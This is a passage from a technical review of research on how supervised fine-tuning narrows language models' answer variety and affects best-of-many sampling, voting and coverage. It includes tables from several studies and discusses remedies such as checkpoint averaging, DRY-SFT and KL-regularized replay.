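| Competition geometry | 0.198 → 0.107 | 0.145 → 0.080 | 71% |
| Following instructions | 0.349 → 0.191 | 0.333 → 0.180 | 97% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.081 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 66% |

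On HumanEval, by contrast, the researchers attribute less than 10% of the loss to real narrowing. They report 38% for MBPP, but their detailed results imply about 65%. A comparison of program structure supports the difference between the two coding tests. After SFT, the average structural distance between two correct programs fell from 0.93 to 0.53 on MBPP, but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval.

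The split is approximate because variety among correct answers is measured only on problems the model solved at least twice. The base model solved fewer problems, so its figures come from an easier set of problems.

A user who needs one correct solution may not care whether the model's other solutions look the same. Variety matters more for majority voting, in which a program samples several answers and keeps the most common one. If each sampled answer to a set of yes-or-no problems has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 15 votes is right about 79% of the time. If the model always solves the same 60% of the problems and always fails the rest, voting leaves its score at 60%.

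On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's score from 56.0% to 80.4%, but the finished Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses models of equal accuracy. On algebra, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model both solved about 49% of problems at the first attempt. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were twice as varied as Think's.

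Voting counts only final answers, so different solutions that reach the same correct answer do not directly improve the result. Variety probably helps because a model that reaches the right answer in different ways also makes different mistakes. The wrong votes are then split among several answers, which makes the correct answer more likely to be the most common. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. It lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA, including the base model's.

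### Better stories that resemble one another

Stories have no single correct answer, so error removal cannot explain a loss of variety so easily. The Olmo 3 researchers gave the models 500 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini compare each model's stories with the base model's:

| Model | Variety of wording | Semantic variety | Logical variety | Effective number of stories out of 16 | Comparisons won against base, % |
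|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.540 | 1.16 | 6.9 | – |
| Think after SFT | 0.73 | 0.240 | 1.13 | 2.9 | 96.8 |
| Think, finished | 0.80 | 0.199 | 1.12 | 2.6 | 97.3 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.72 | 0.276 | 1.02 | 3.2 | 93.1 |
| Instruct, finished | 0.79 | 0.202 | 1.02 | 2.6 | 97.3 |

The finished models won more than 97% of comparisons but wrote far fewer distinct stories, and both changes had mostly happened by the end of SFT. Variety of wording more than tripled, so the stories would have seemed more diverse to anyone who counted only repeated phrases.

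The win rates are compatible with the loss of variety because the judge never compared two stories by the same model. The comparison is also easy to win, since base models often respond badly to plain prompts.

A narrow range of answers may matter more for questions on which people reasonably disagree. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the finished Think model lost 78% of its semantic variety. Its logical score stayed above 1, which indicates that its answers still contradicted one another, while Instruct's score fell to 0.95. The researchers could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different opinions or incoherence.

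### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks require unpredictable answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. Only Tulu-SFT had no tuning beyond SFT, so its results can be used to estimate how much of the change from the base models came from SFT.

When West and Potts asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, all the tuned models strongly favoured 7, though Tulu-SFT was the least biased. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models used the numbers more evenly but avoided repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which truly random draws would produce only about 0.15% of the time.

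The models then played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see the probabilities of their next moves. A predictable player loses to such an opponent. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
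| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

SFT accounts for between a fifth and a third of the full Tulu recipe's performance loss at rock-paper-scissors, and for more than half of its performance loss at hide-and-seek. The tuned models were also more predictable after winning or drawing a round than after losing one, which was not consistently true of the base models.

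In the poetry test, people compared four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama Instruct and the full Tulu model. On each of four topics, they ranked the base model's poem most original and a tuned model's poem most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Training on human preferences could therefore favour pleasant poems over original ones. The test left out Tulu-SFT and covered only four topics, so it provides little evidence about SFT.

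### Whether SFT narrows answers by nature

One argument that SFT must narrow a model's answers is that a mathematics problem may have many valid solutions, but the training set usually contains only one. *TMS* (2026) argues that the cross-entropy loss then takes probability away from all the others. In its experiments on competition mathematics, SFT raised accuracy but sharply reduced the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread. Part of that fall must come from removing errors, because a model that always reached the right result would have an entropy of zero.

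*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) tested the claim more broadly by fine-tuning six models on Alpaca with LoRA. Three of the models (Mistral, OLMo 2 and Pythia) had only been pretrained. The study measured how much answers to the same prompt overlapped in words and phrases, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher scores mean less variety. A judge model rated quality from 0 to 5.

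| Model | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short instructions | Quality, short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 → 22.5 | 3.9 → 4.8 | 12.7 → 44.5 | 3.8 → 4.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 → 24.5 | 3.7 → 4.8 | 13.9 → 45.0 | 3.8 → 4.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 → 23.8 | 2.9 → 3.7 | 8.4 → 35.9 | 2.6 → 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 → 22.6 | 3.5 → 4.7 | 12.2 → 44.5 | 3.5 → 4.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 → 22.3 | 2.9 → 4.6 | 31.5 → 44.9 | 3.8 → 4.1 |
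| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 → 24.8 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 17.6 → 46.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |

Variety fell in every case except Qwen3's stories. This exception probably arose because Qwen3 kept trying to reason step by step before this fine-tuning. The wording became more repetitive, unlike in the Olmo 3 study, so the effect on wording evidently depends on the data and the measure.

Klypa and Cherednichenko blame two processes: the model neglects rare patterns in the new data, and it forgets some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They designed a loss against both, called TOFU (tempered focal). For a token to which the model gives probability p, the loss is

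−g(p) · β · log p_β

The weight g(p) concentrates training on tokens the model has not yet learned. With a typical setting, the weight is about 1.22 for a token with probability 0.1, 0.60 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.9. TALR, described earlier, does nearly the opposite, giving less weight to improbable tokens in order to limit forgetting.

The other part, p_β, is the token's probability after sharpening at a temperature β below 1. If the model gives the example's token a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, sharpening at β = 0.5 raises 0.8 to 0.94. The upward push on the token's logit, before weighting by g, then falls from 0.2 to 0.06. The push therefore weakens while the model still gives alternatives some probability.

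With TOFU, overlap between stories was 10.8 to 12.7, compared with 22.3 to 24.8 after ordinary SFT, and quality was only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. Each half of the method also increased variety when used alone. This is only indirect evidence for the two proposed causes, because any loss that keeps a model less confident will make its answers more varied, regardless of what had narrowed them.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute that SFT narrows answers by nature. They compare the tuned model with its target, the distribution that the training answers come from, instead of with the base model. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical:

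C(p) = Σ p(a)²

If a population gives two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the collision probability is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A model with a higher figure is too uniform, and one with a lower figure is too scattered. Averaged over many training runs on fresh samples, the difference between the model q and the target p is

E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b

Here the variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ between runs, and b is the bias, the average error in each probability. The first two terms cannot be negative, so they always push towards uniformity. The last term can have either sign. For the 0.8/0.2 target, three possible outcomes are:

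| Model's probabilities after SFT | Variance | Squared bias | Last term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9/0.1 in half the runs, 0.7/0.3 in the rest | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 0.9/0.1 in every run | 0 | 0.02 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| 0.65/0.35 in every run | 0 | 0.045 | −0.18 | −0.135 |

If a model starts out giving the common answer too much probability and learns only part of the target, its answers end up varying too little, as in the second row. If it instead starts out with its probability spread across many answers, they can end up varying too much, as in the third row.

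Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability is at most √KL(p‖q), the square root of the KL divergence from the data to the model. SFT minimises this divergence, so a model that learns the target perfectly also matches its variety. But the guarantee is weak for open-ended writing. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap can be as large as 0.1. For a prompt with 1,000 equally likely stories, a gap that large would allow a model that effectively produces only ten of them.

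They tested the theory by fine-tuning four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question with fixed options. Three of the models began with collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began closest to the human level, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised its collision probability to 2.22 times that level on one survey before more data brought it back down. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of the human level.

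The same four models were also trained on human-written programs for coding problems. Before this training, the two Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human ones and the two Gemma models' programs were less varied. All four moved towards the human level. But matching the amount of variety does not guarantee the right answers. A model that swapped the probabilities of two answers, 0.8 and 0.2, would still have exactly the right collision probability.

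The two sets of results are compatible because they use different reference points. In the first section's example of short and long answers, an evenly divided model that learned the data's 90:10 split perfectly would become much less varied than before, but exactly as varied as the data. Small datasets can narrow it further through the variance and bias terms. The surveys recorded many people's answers to the same question, while an instruction dataset often has one answer per prompt, and sometimes all the answers come from one or two models. SFT as developers usually practise it therefore normally narrows the range of answers, but the loss does not require this. When Olmo 3's developers trained the already narrow Think checkpoint on answers from more sources, its answers became more varied.

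## The average answer and the best answer

A narrow range of answers costs little to a user who asks once, but it can cost more to someone who samples many answers and keeps the best. That person's expected score with n samples is

B(n) = E[max(r₁, …, rₙ)]

Here r₁ to rₙ are the scores of n answers sampled independently for the same prompt. B(1) is the average score, and if answers are scored only as right or wrong, B(n) is pass@n.

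Fine-tuning can raise the average and lower the best at the same time. Suppose an untuned model writes an answer worth 9 out of 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise one worth 3, while a tuned model always writes an answer worth 7. The chance that n untuned answers include a 9 is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so for the untuned model

B(n) = 3 + 6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
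| Untuned model | 4.20 | 5.16 | 5.93 | 6.54 | 7.03 | 7.99 | 8.83 |
| Tuned model | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the user can pick out the best sample, the tuned model is better with up to four samples and worse with five or more. A user who picks at random gets an average of 4.2 from the untuned model, however many samples there are. If the user spots an available 9 only 80% of the time and otherwise takes a 3, the untuned model needs nine samples to overtake the tuned one, and at 60% no number of samples is enough.

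### The argument that fine-tuning loses the best answers

The claim that SFT costs a model its best answers rests on four premises:

- The training examples are worse than the best answers the model could already write.
- Training moves probability from those best answers to answers like the examples.
- The best answers become too rare to turn up in a practical number of samples.
- Someone, or some program, would have recognised them if they had turned up.

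The examples may be better than anything the model usually writes, as when experts supply them or a developer keeps only the best of the model's own samples. But fine-tuning on good examples can still make the best of many samples from the model worse. In the mathematics experiments described below, the training answers were correct, and the harm appeared on other problems.

Training that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely, but those need not be the best answers. If the untuned model in the example learned to replace only its 3s with 7s, it would write a 9 with probability 0.2 and a 7 otherwise. Its average would be 7.4, and it would beat both of the other models at any number of samples. The ordinary SFT loss does not favour this result, because it lowers the probability of every alternative to the training example, regardless of quality.

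How rare is too rare depends on the number of samples. To have a 90% chance of seeing an answer at least once, a user needs 11 samples if its probability is 0.2, 114 if it is 0.02, and 1,151 if it is 0.002. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise by comparing the model π̂ with a source of good answers π:

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

This is the share of the source's answers that the model gives at least N times less often than the source does. They prove that a small share is both necessary and sufficient for the best of roughly N samples to do nearly as well as the source. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between these two frequencies, so it can improve while a few good answers become very rare. This happened in their experiment on finding paths through graphs. They also prove that next-token training tends to make the share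 small, even when the divergence over a whole answer remains large, so the loss does not suppress rare answers in general.

The last premise holds for programs with good tests and for formal proofs, which software can check, but it is much less certain for essays and stories.

### Four passes through the same answers

The best-known evidence comes from Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 500 others. The training answers gave only the final result, with no reasoning. After each epoch, or pass through the data, they measured the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in up to about 4,000 attempts:

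| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| Epoch 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| Epoch 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| Epoch 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

The average answer improved throughout, while the score with 4,000 attempts fell by almost 20 points. The pattern was similar for Llama-3-70B, whose score rose from 5.9% to 7.9% with one attempt but fell from 84.2% to 65.9% with 4,000.

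The table has no row for the untuned model, so it shows that longer training did harm, but not whether SFT left the model worse than it began. The harm was much smaller when the training answers included worked reasoning, as they usually do in practice. With those answers, the score for 64 attempts rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, and the drop to 60.9% after five was within the margin of error.

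### Confidence in wrong answers

Such a reversal is impossible with a single problem whose answers are either right or wrong. If training raises the probability p of a correct answer, it also raises 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability of at least one correct answer in N attempts, for every N. The example of 9s, 7s and 3s needs only one prompt because it has more than two scores. Over several problems, the result depends on how the successes are spread. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the two models from the first section's benchmark. With seven attempts per problem, the model that solves each problem 10% of the time overtakes the one that always solves the first problem and never the second.

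The best strategy therefore depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model has narrowed a type of problem to two candidate answers, the first right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the model always gives the first, it solves 60% of the problems, however many attempts it has. With two attempts, it does best by giving the first answer with probability 0.6 each time, which solves 76%. With ten, the best probability is about 0.51, and the model solves 99.9%. Chen and colleagues prove more general limits on how confident the best strategy can be, and these limits fall as the number of attempts grows.

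In their experiment, the model moved in the opposite direction. They measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to the answer it produces by always taking the most probable token. Confidence on the test problems rose with each epoch, and by the end only a small portion of the highly confident answers were correct. Sampling more answers from such a model helps little, because it mostly repeats the same mistake.

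In principle, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so minimising it need not cause this overconfidence. But each training problem has only one recorded answer, and a model trained on it repeatedly can keep lowering the loss by becoming more certain of that answer. That certainty can then carry over to problems the model gets wrong.

Easy problems began to do harm before the first epoch ended, so repetition is not the whole cause. Chen and colleagues calculated how an update on unseen problems of each difficulty level would affect the model's test performance with 256 attempts. Early in the epoch, every level helped. When the epoch was 86% complete, the second-easiest level no longer helped and the easiest did harm. The model was already likely to solve easy problems within 256 attempts, so further training on them mainly made it more confident.

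*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces the misplaced confidence to training examples that show a choice without the reason for it. Small models were given chains of simple equations in which two paths lead from the starting variable, but only one reaches the variable the model has to find. The training solutions followed the correct path without explaining how to identify it. As training went on, accuracy with one attempt improved, while accuracy with many attempts rose and then fell. The models became highly confident in their choice of path, whether or not it was correct.

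When the solutions worked backwards from the target, which removes the choice, accuracy was close to perfect at every number of attempts and stayed there. Giving a short reason for the choice in the forward solutions also prevented the decline. These comparisons are strong evidence about the cause because they changed only the explanation of the same equations.

The same researchers then trained models on school mathematics with equal numbers of solutions in prose and in Python code. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, accuracy over many attempts eventually fell sharply. When each problem came with both kinds, it fell only slightly. The overall mixture was the same, so a varied dataset is not enough to prevent the sharp fall if each prompt has only one kind of answer.

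In a further experiment, making tuned models begin their solutions with different likely first tokens recovered much of the lost performance without retraining. The models could therefore still produce at least some of the missing solutions.

### How much of the score is luck

A model that gets thousands of attempts at a question with a short answer can succeed by guessing. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that chose at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding the right one in one attempt, 23% in 256, and about 98% in 4,000. After one epoch on MATH, Llama-3-8B scored 0.2%, 30.5% and 80.5% on AIME 2024 with the same numbers of attempts, so with 4,000 it did worse than chance.

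After four epochs, its score with 4,000 attempts had fallen to 35.8%, while its score with one attempt had risen to 1.9%. Most of this fall probably happened because the model guessed among fewer numbers, not because it forgot how to solve the problems. Answers on MATH take more varied forms, but many are small whole numbers, so guessing probably accounts for part of the 82.5% too.

A 2025 paper on reasoning benchmarks, which shares the short title *Beyond pass@k* with the paper on code cited earlier, describes the problem mathematically. For any threshold τ, a model solves some share of the problems with probability at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of these shares, and as k grows, the weight moves towards the lowest thresholds. With 4,000 attempts, 98% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.1%. The paper recommends reporting the shares themselves, which would distinguish a model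 that solves a problem one time in ten from one that solves it one time in 3,000.

Luck matters less when a model has fewer attempts and the checks are stricter. A program rarely passes thorough tests by accident, so results on code are better evidence of whether a model has kept or lost a useful ability.

### Comparisons with the model before tuning

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, make the comparison missing from the MATH experiment. They fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on one mathematics dataset and, separately, on three coding datasets, which gave 18 combinations of dataset and test. For each combination, they took the problems that the base model solved in between 5% and 95% of 16 attempts, and estimated how much SFT had lowered the success rate on some and raised it on others.

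The losses outweighed the gains in 11 of the 18 combinations. This is direct evidence that ordinary SFT can, but does not always, remove solutions that the base model could produce. The count excludes problems that the base model almost never solved, where SFT could only have helped.

SFT can also increase the number of problems a model solves in many attempts. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, write five solutions to each coding problem. Each time, the prompt contained the earlier solutions and asked for a different one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on all five as if each were an answer to the problem alone, without checking whether they were correct. These are the percentages of problems solved:

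| Test | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 100 attempts, before | 100 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7 | 73.5 | 85.1 | 96.0 |
| MBPP+ | 66.5 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 87.4 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 35.7 | 29.3 | 50.7 | 63.2 |

The tuned model overtook the original by the second attempt on the first two tests and by the third on DS-1000. Training on five solutions the model had written independently changed the scores for 100 attempts by only −3.4 to +1.8 points, so the gain came from making the solutions deliberately different. The gain also appeared on problems left out of training. The method used the same cross-entropy loss that did harm in the MATH experiment, but with several different answers to each problem. It started from a model whose answers already varied little, so it may help a base model less.

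Reinforcement learning also has mixed effects. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that after this training, models usually did better with one attempt and worse with 1,024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, one model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

### Training for many attempts

If a user will draw N samples, training can aim for at least one success among them. Chen and colleagues call their version direct coverage optimization (DCO). Its loss for an example answer with probability p is

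L = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

This is the negative logarithm of the chance that the answer appears at least once in N samples. It produces the same update as cross-entropy, multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 1, F is always 1 and the method is ordinary SFT. With N = 256, F is about 0.88 for an answer with probability 0.001, 0.21 at 0.01, and almost zero at 0.05. Training therefore nearly stops on an answer once the model is likely to produce it within 256 attempts. This limits the model's confidence and reduces the influence of easy problems.

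On MATH with worked reasoning, training for five epochs with an approximate version at N = 64 raised the score for 64 attempts from 60.9% with cross-entropy to 64.3%, but lowered the score for one attempt from 9.9% to 7.8%. No single setting was best for every number of attempts, so a developer has to know roughly how many samples users will draw before choosing one.

Chen and colleagues also tested the idea on formal proofs, where a proof checker rejects lucky guesses. Training a model with a limit on its confidence at each step of a proof raised the share of theorems proved on the MiniF2F test from 37.4% to at most 39.5%. Five models trained with different limits together proved 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model given the same total number of attempts. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining models that searched in different ways.

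Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extend the approach to other ways of using many samples. They write the probability of success after sampling and selection as a function p̃ of the probability p of the correct answer, and multiply the ordinary update by

w = (p / p̃) × (dp̃ / dp)

The multiplier measures how much a small relative increase in p improves the final result. For a user who needs one success in N attempts, it equals F. For majority voting, it relies on an approximation that counts reaching a set number of votes as success. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.35 and its strongest rival 0.1, the correct answer will probably win the vote already, but ordinary SFT keeps pushing its probability towards 1.

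They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH, starting with two epochs of ordinary SFT. Training the model to do well over 64 attempts then raised its 64-attempt score from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered its single-attempt score from 15.8% to 13.5%. With majority voting over 64 samples, the best version scored 26.2%, compared with 23.9% for ordinary SFT. Both figures have a standard error of about two points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

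One of their reinforcement-learning experiments used graded scores, like the example of 9s, 7s and 3s. A model had to design proteins whose tendency to repel water complemented that of a given protein, and a formula scored each design. The average score was 7.26 with ordinary training and 5.82 with training for the best of four. The best of 32 samples scored 8.89 with ordinary training and 9.94 with training for the best of four. The selector was perfect because the formula that picked the best design also defined "best".

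Malladi and colleagues use a simpler method, which skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since training began. It raised the score for 16 attempts in 15 of their 18 combinations, with the largest gain from 24.2% to 41.0%. They then continued training some of the models with reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce correct answers that the model samples. After this stage, the models that had skipped examples scored 1.2 to 3.9 points higher with a single attempt in all five comparisons, although they had scored lower before it in the three coding comparisons. Losing rare good answers during SFT can therefore also harm users who ask only once, if another stage of training follows.

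### Picking out the best answer

Without tests or a proof checker, a program might choose the answer that the model gives the highest probability. SFT makes this riskier. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 12 measures of confidence in six models fine-tuned for translation, reading comprehension or mathematics. In 112 of the 216 combinations, confidence became a worse guide to which answers were better, and in the other 104 a better one. The original model's results did not predict which would happen.

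The probabilities of the models' answers tended to rise during training whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell for 51% of answers between the first epoch and the end of training. This fits the account of overconfidence in the MATH experiment. However, if every probability rose together, repeated samples would become more alike, but the ranking of answers could stay the same. The changes in ranking are therefore a separate problem, which affects anyone who uses the model's confidence to choose an answer.

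Another option is to use a reward model to choose the answer. Drawing more samples then makes it more likely that one of them scores highly because of the reward model's mistakes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that this method can still be the best way to win pairwise comparisons if the developer tunes it properly and both the language model and the reward model are good enough.

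Reward models may not be good enough at judging creative writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) found that leading language models and reward models were little better than chance at judging writing quality. A reward model trained on experts' edits matched expert preferences 66% of the time, or 72% when its scores for the two texts being compared were far apart.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), two base models asked to pick the "more creative" story chose an intact story over a scrambled copy 95% and 88% of the time. After post-training, small models could confidently judge creativity in ways that no longer matched what a reader would mean by the word. One SFT-trained model seemed to treat "creative" as "unusual", which favours scrambled text.

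Few studies have asked people or reliable judges to pick the best of many open-ended answers from a base model and its tuned version. The Olmo 3 study compared stories one pair at a time, and *CreativeInstruct* (2026) measured the variety and typical quality of stories. Neither result shows which model wrote the best story in a large batch. The claim that SFT stops a model from producing its best writing is therefore plausible but largely untested.

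A proper test would need to measure the spread of quality as well as the average. Suppose readers' scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for the base model, and an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the tuned one. The base model's best story would overtake the tuned model's after between 25 and 30 samples from each. If the tuned model's standard deviation were 1 instead, it would take more than 10,000 samples, which is more than an editor would read. We cannot tell from existing measures of variety which case is closer to the truth, because stories can have similar plots but differ greatly in quality, or have different plots and all be mediocre.

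## How far style can be controlled without losing quality

Many of the quality losses described so far came from training in one particular way, for example with a high learning rate, one answer per prompt, or answers in another model's voice. A different way of training might have given the same control with a smaller loss of quality.

### Trade-offs and poor recipes

A recipe here means everything the developer does, including the data, the loss, the settings and any prompt. Let c(r) be the control that recipe r achieves, such as the share of answers in the wanted style, and let q(r) be the quality of those answers on whichever measure matters. The best quality available with at least control c is

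Q(c) = max { q(r) : c(r) ≥ c }

The graph of this function against c is called the frontier. A true trade-off exists wherever the frontier slopes downwards, because more control there lowers the best achievable quality. A recipe's total loss is the original model's quality minus q(r). The unavoidable loss is the part that remains even on the frontier. A better recipe would remove the rest, Q(c) − q(r).

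An experiment that finds a better training recipe proves that a loss of quality was avoidable, but no experiment can prove that a loss was unavoidable, because nobody can try every recipe.

Sampling from the original model and discarding every answer in the wrong style gives a lower bound on the quality achievable with full control of style. Suppose a model answers in one dry sentence 5% of the time, and those answers score 6.8 on average, compared with 7.0 for all its answers. Keeping only the dry answers gives complete control and lowers the average score by 0.2 points, though it takes 20 samples on average to get one usable answer. If a model tuned to be dry scores 6.0, at least 0.8 points of its 1.0-point loss were avoidable. Filtering keeps the original model's best dry answers available, so the only good answers it excludes are those in other styles. The method is impractical for a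 style that the original model almost never produces, such as the voice of a particular novelist.

### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

In the previous section, longer training raised the score for one attempt and lowered the score for many, which looks like a trade-off. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, removed much of it by averaging the weights of two checkpoints:

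w = ½ w(early) + ½ w(late)

Researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems for ten passes. Under ordinary SFT, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early (pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts). Both pass@1 and pass@k kept rising under WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of later checkpoints with those of the checkpoint from the first pass. When a vote or a reward model picked the final answer, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better on competition mathematics than the last checkpoint without averaging.

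Stopping early or raising the temperature helped pass@k only by lowering pass@1. The reason is easiest to see with two attempts, where

pass@2 = 1 − (m² + v)

Here m is the average error rate over the problems and v is the variance of that rate between problems. With two attempts, a model that solves every problem half the time has m = 0.5 and v = 0, so it scores 75%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has m = 0.5 and v = 0.25, so it scores 50%. SFT lowers m but raises v. A high temperature does the reverse, and averaging lowers both. For larger k, Dang and colleagues prove only an upper limit, which can be far above the actual score. With 16 attempts the second model still scores 50%, while the limit is 99.6%.

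Averaging does not always work this well. In an earlier experiment, averaging a medical model with the original cut its medical score to 25.7%. Dang and colleagues averaged two checkpoints that had both already learned the task, which may be why they saw no similar drop. In their largest test, with a 7-billion-parameter model and broader reasoning data, SFT slowed the growth of pass@k but did not reverse it. Averaging still improved both scores, but they leave open what its limits are in larger models.

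### Training a model to vary its answers

DRY-SFT, described in the previous section, trains a model on its own deliberately different programs. This adds variety that the model did not show by default, whereas averaging keeps variety that further training would remove. Fithian and colleagues applied DRY-SFT to nine models. The six whose correct programs had varied least gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with strict tests, when allowed 100 attempts per problem. The method did not help models whose programs were already varied.

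The cost to single attempts depended partly on the recipe. In a separate comparison, training on two programs per problem instead of five or more gave these changes, in percentage points:

| Test | 1 attempt | 95% interval | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | −0.8 | −3.6 to +2.0 | +7.9 |
| MBPP+ | +0.9 | −1.3 to +3.3 | +10.2 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | −4.6 | −6.2 to −3.2 | +10.1 |

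On the two general programming tests, most of the benefit came with no detectable drop in score. On data science, scores dropped at every setting. The drop grew to 7.4 points with more programs per problem, but those runs also involved more training steps, which may have caused the larger drop.

Raising the temperature gave part of the benefit of DRY-SFT without any training. At the best temperature, 2.6, the original model solved 91.0% of the HumanEval+ problems within 100 attempts, compared with 85.1% at the usual temperature and 96.0% after DRY-SFT. The uncertainty ranges for the best temperature and for DRY-SFT overlap, but DRY-SFT's correct programs varied more in structure. Fithian and colleagues tested only code, where software can identify the correct programs.

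### Penalties and replay

To protect abilities outside the training data, a developer can penalise the model for moving away from the original and mix general text into the training. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested both with the loss

L = −log p(y|x) + β KL(tuned ‖ original)

A larger β holds the model closer to its original predictions. For replay, the method of mixing in old training data, they used public web text, because developers rarely release the data they trained on. They fine-tuned four Qwen 2.5 models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of each of five tasks, including simplifying text, replying with empathy and writing headlines. The gain is the rise in BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles the reference answer. It started at around 81, and it suits a study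 of style because it rewards answers that read like the examples. These are the averages in points:

| Replay texts per example | β | Gain on the new task | Drop in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.7 | −0.1 |

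Plain fine-tuning was far from the best achievable trade-off between learning and general performance. It lowered the models' general score by 15.4 points and left the 14-billion-parameter model scoring below the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter one. With three replay texts per example and a small penalty, the models learned slightly more and lost only 2.0 points, so at least 13.4 points of the original loss were avoidable. Eliminating the remaining 2-point loss meant giving up about a third of the gain. A small trade-off therefore remains within this family of recipes. It was larger for the biggest model, which still lost 3.8 points with the same replay and penalty.

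A better training recipe might shrink it further. Riemer and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout, and lower rates had prevented much of the forgetting in earlier experiments. Replaying one text per example also doubles the compute needed for training. The penalty adds little overhead with LoRA, since the original weights are already in memory.

### Learning in the model's own voice

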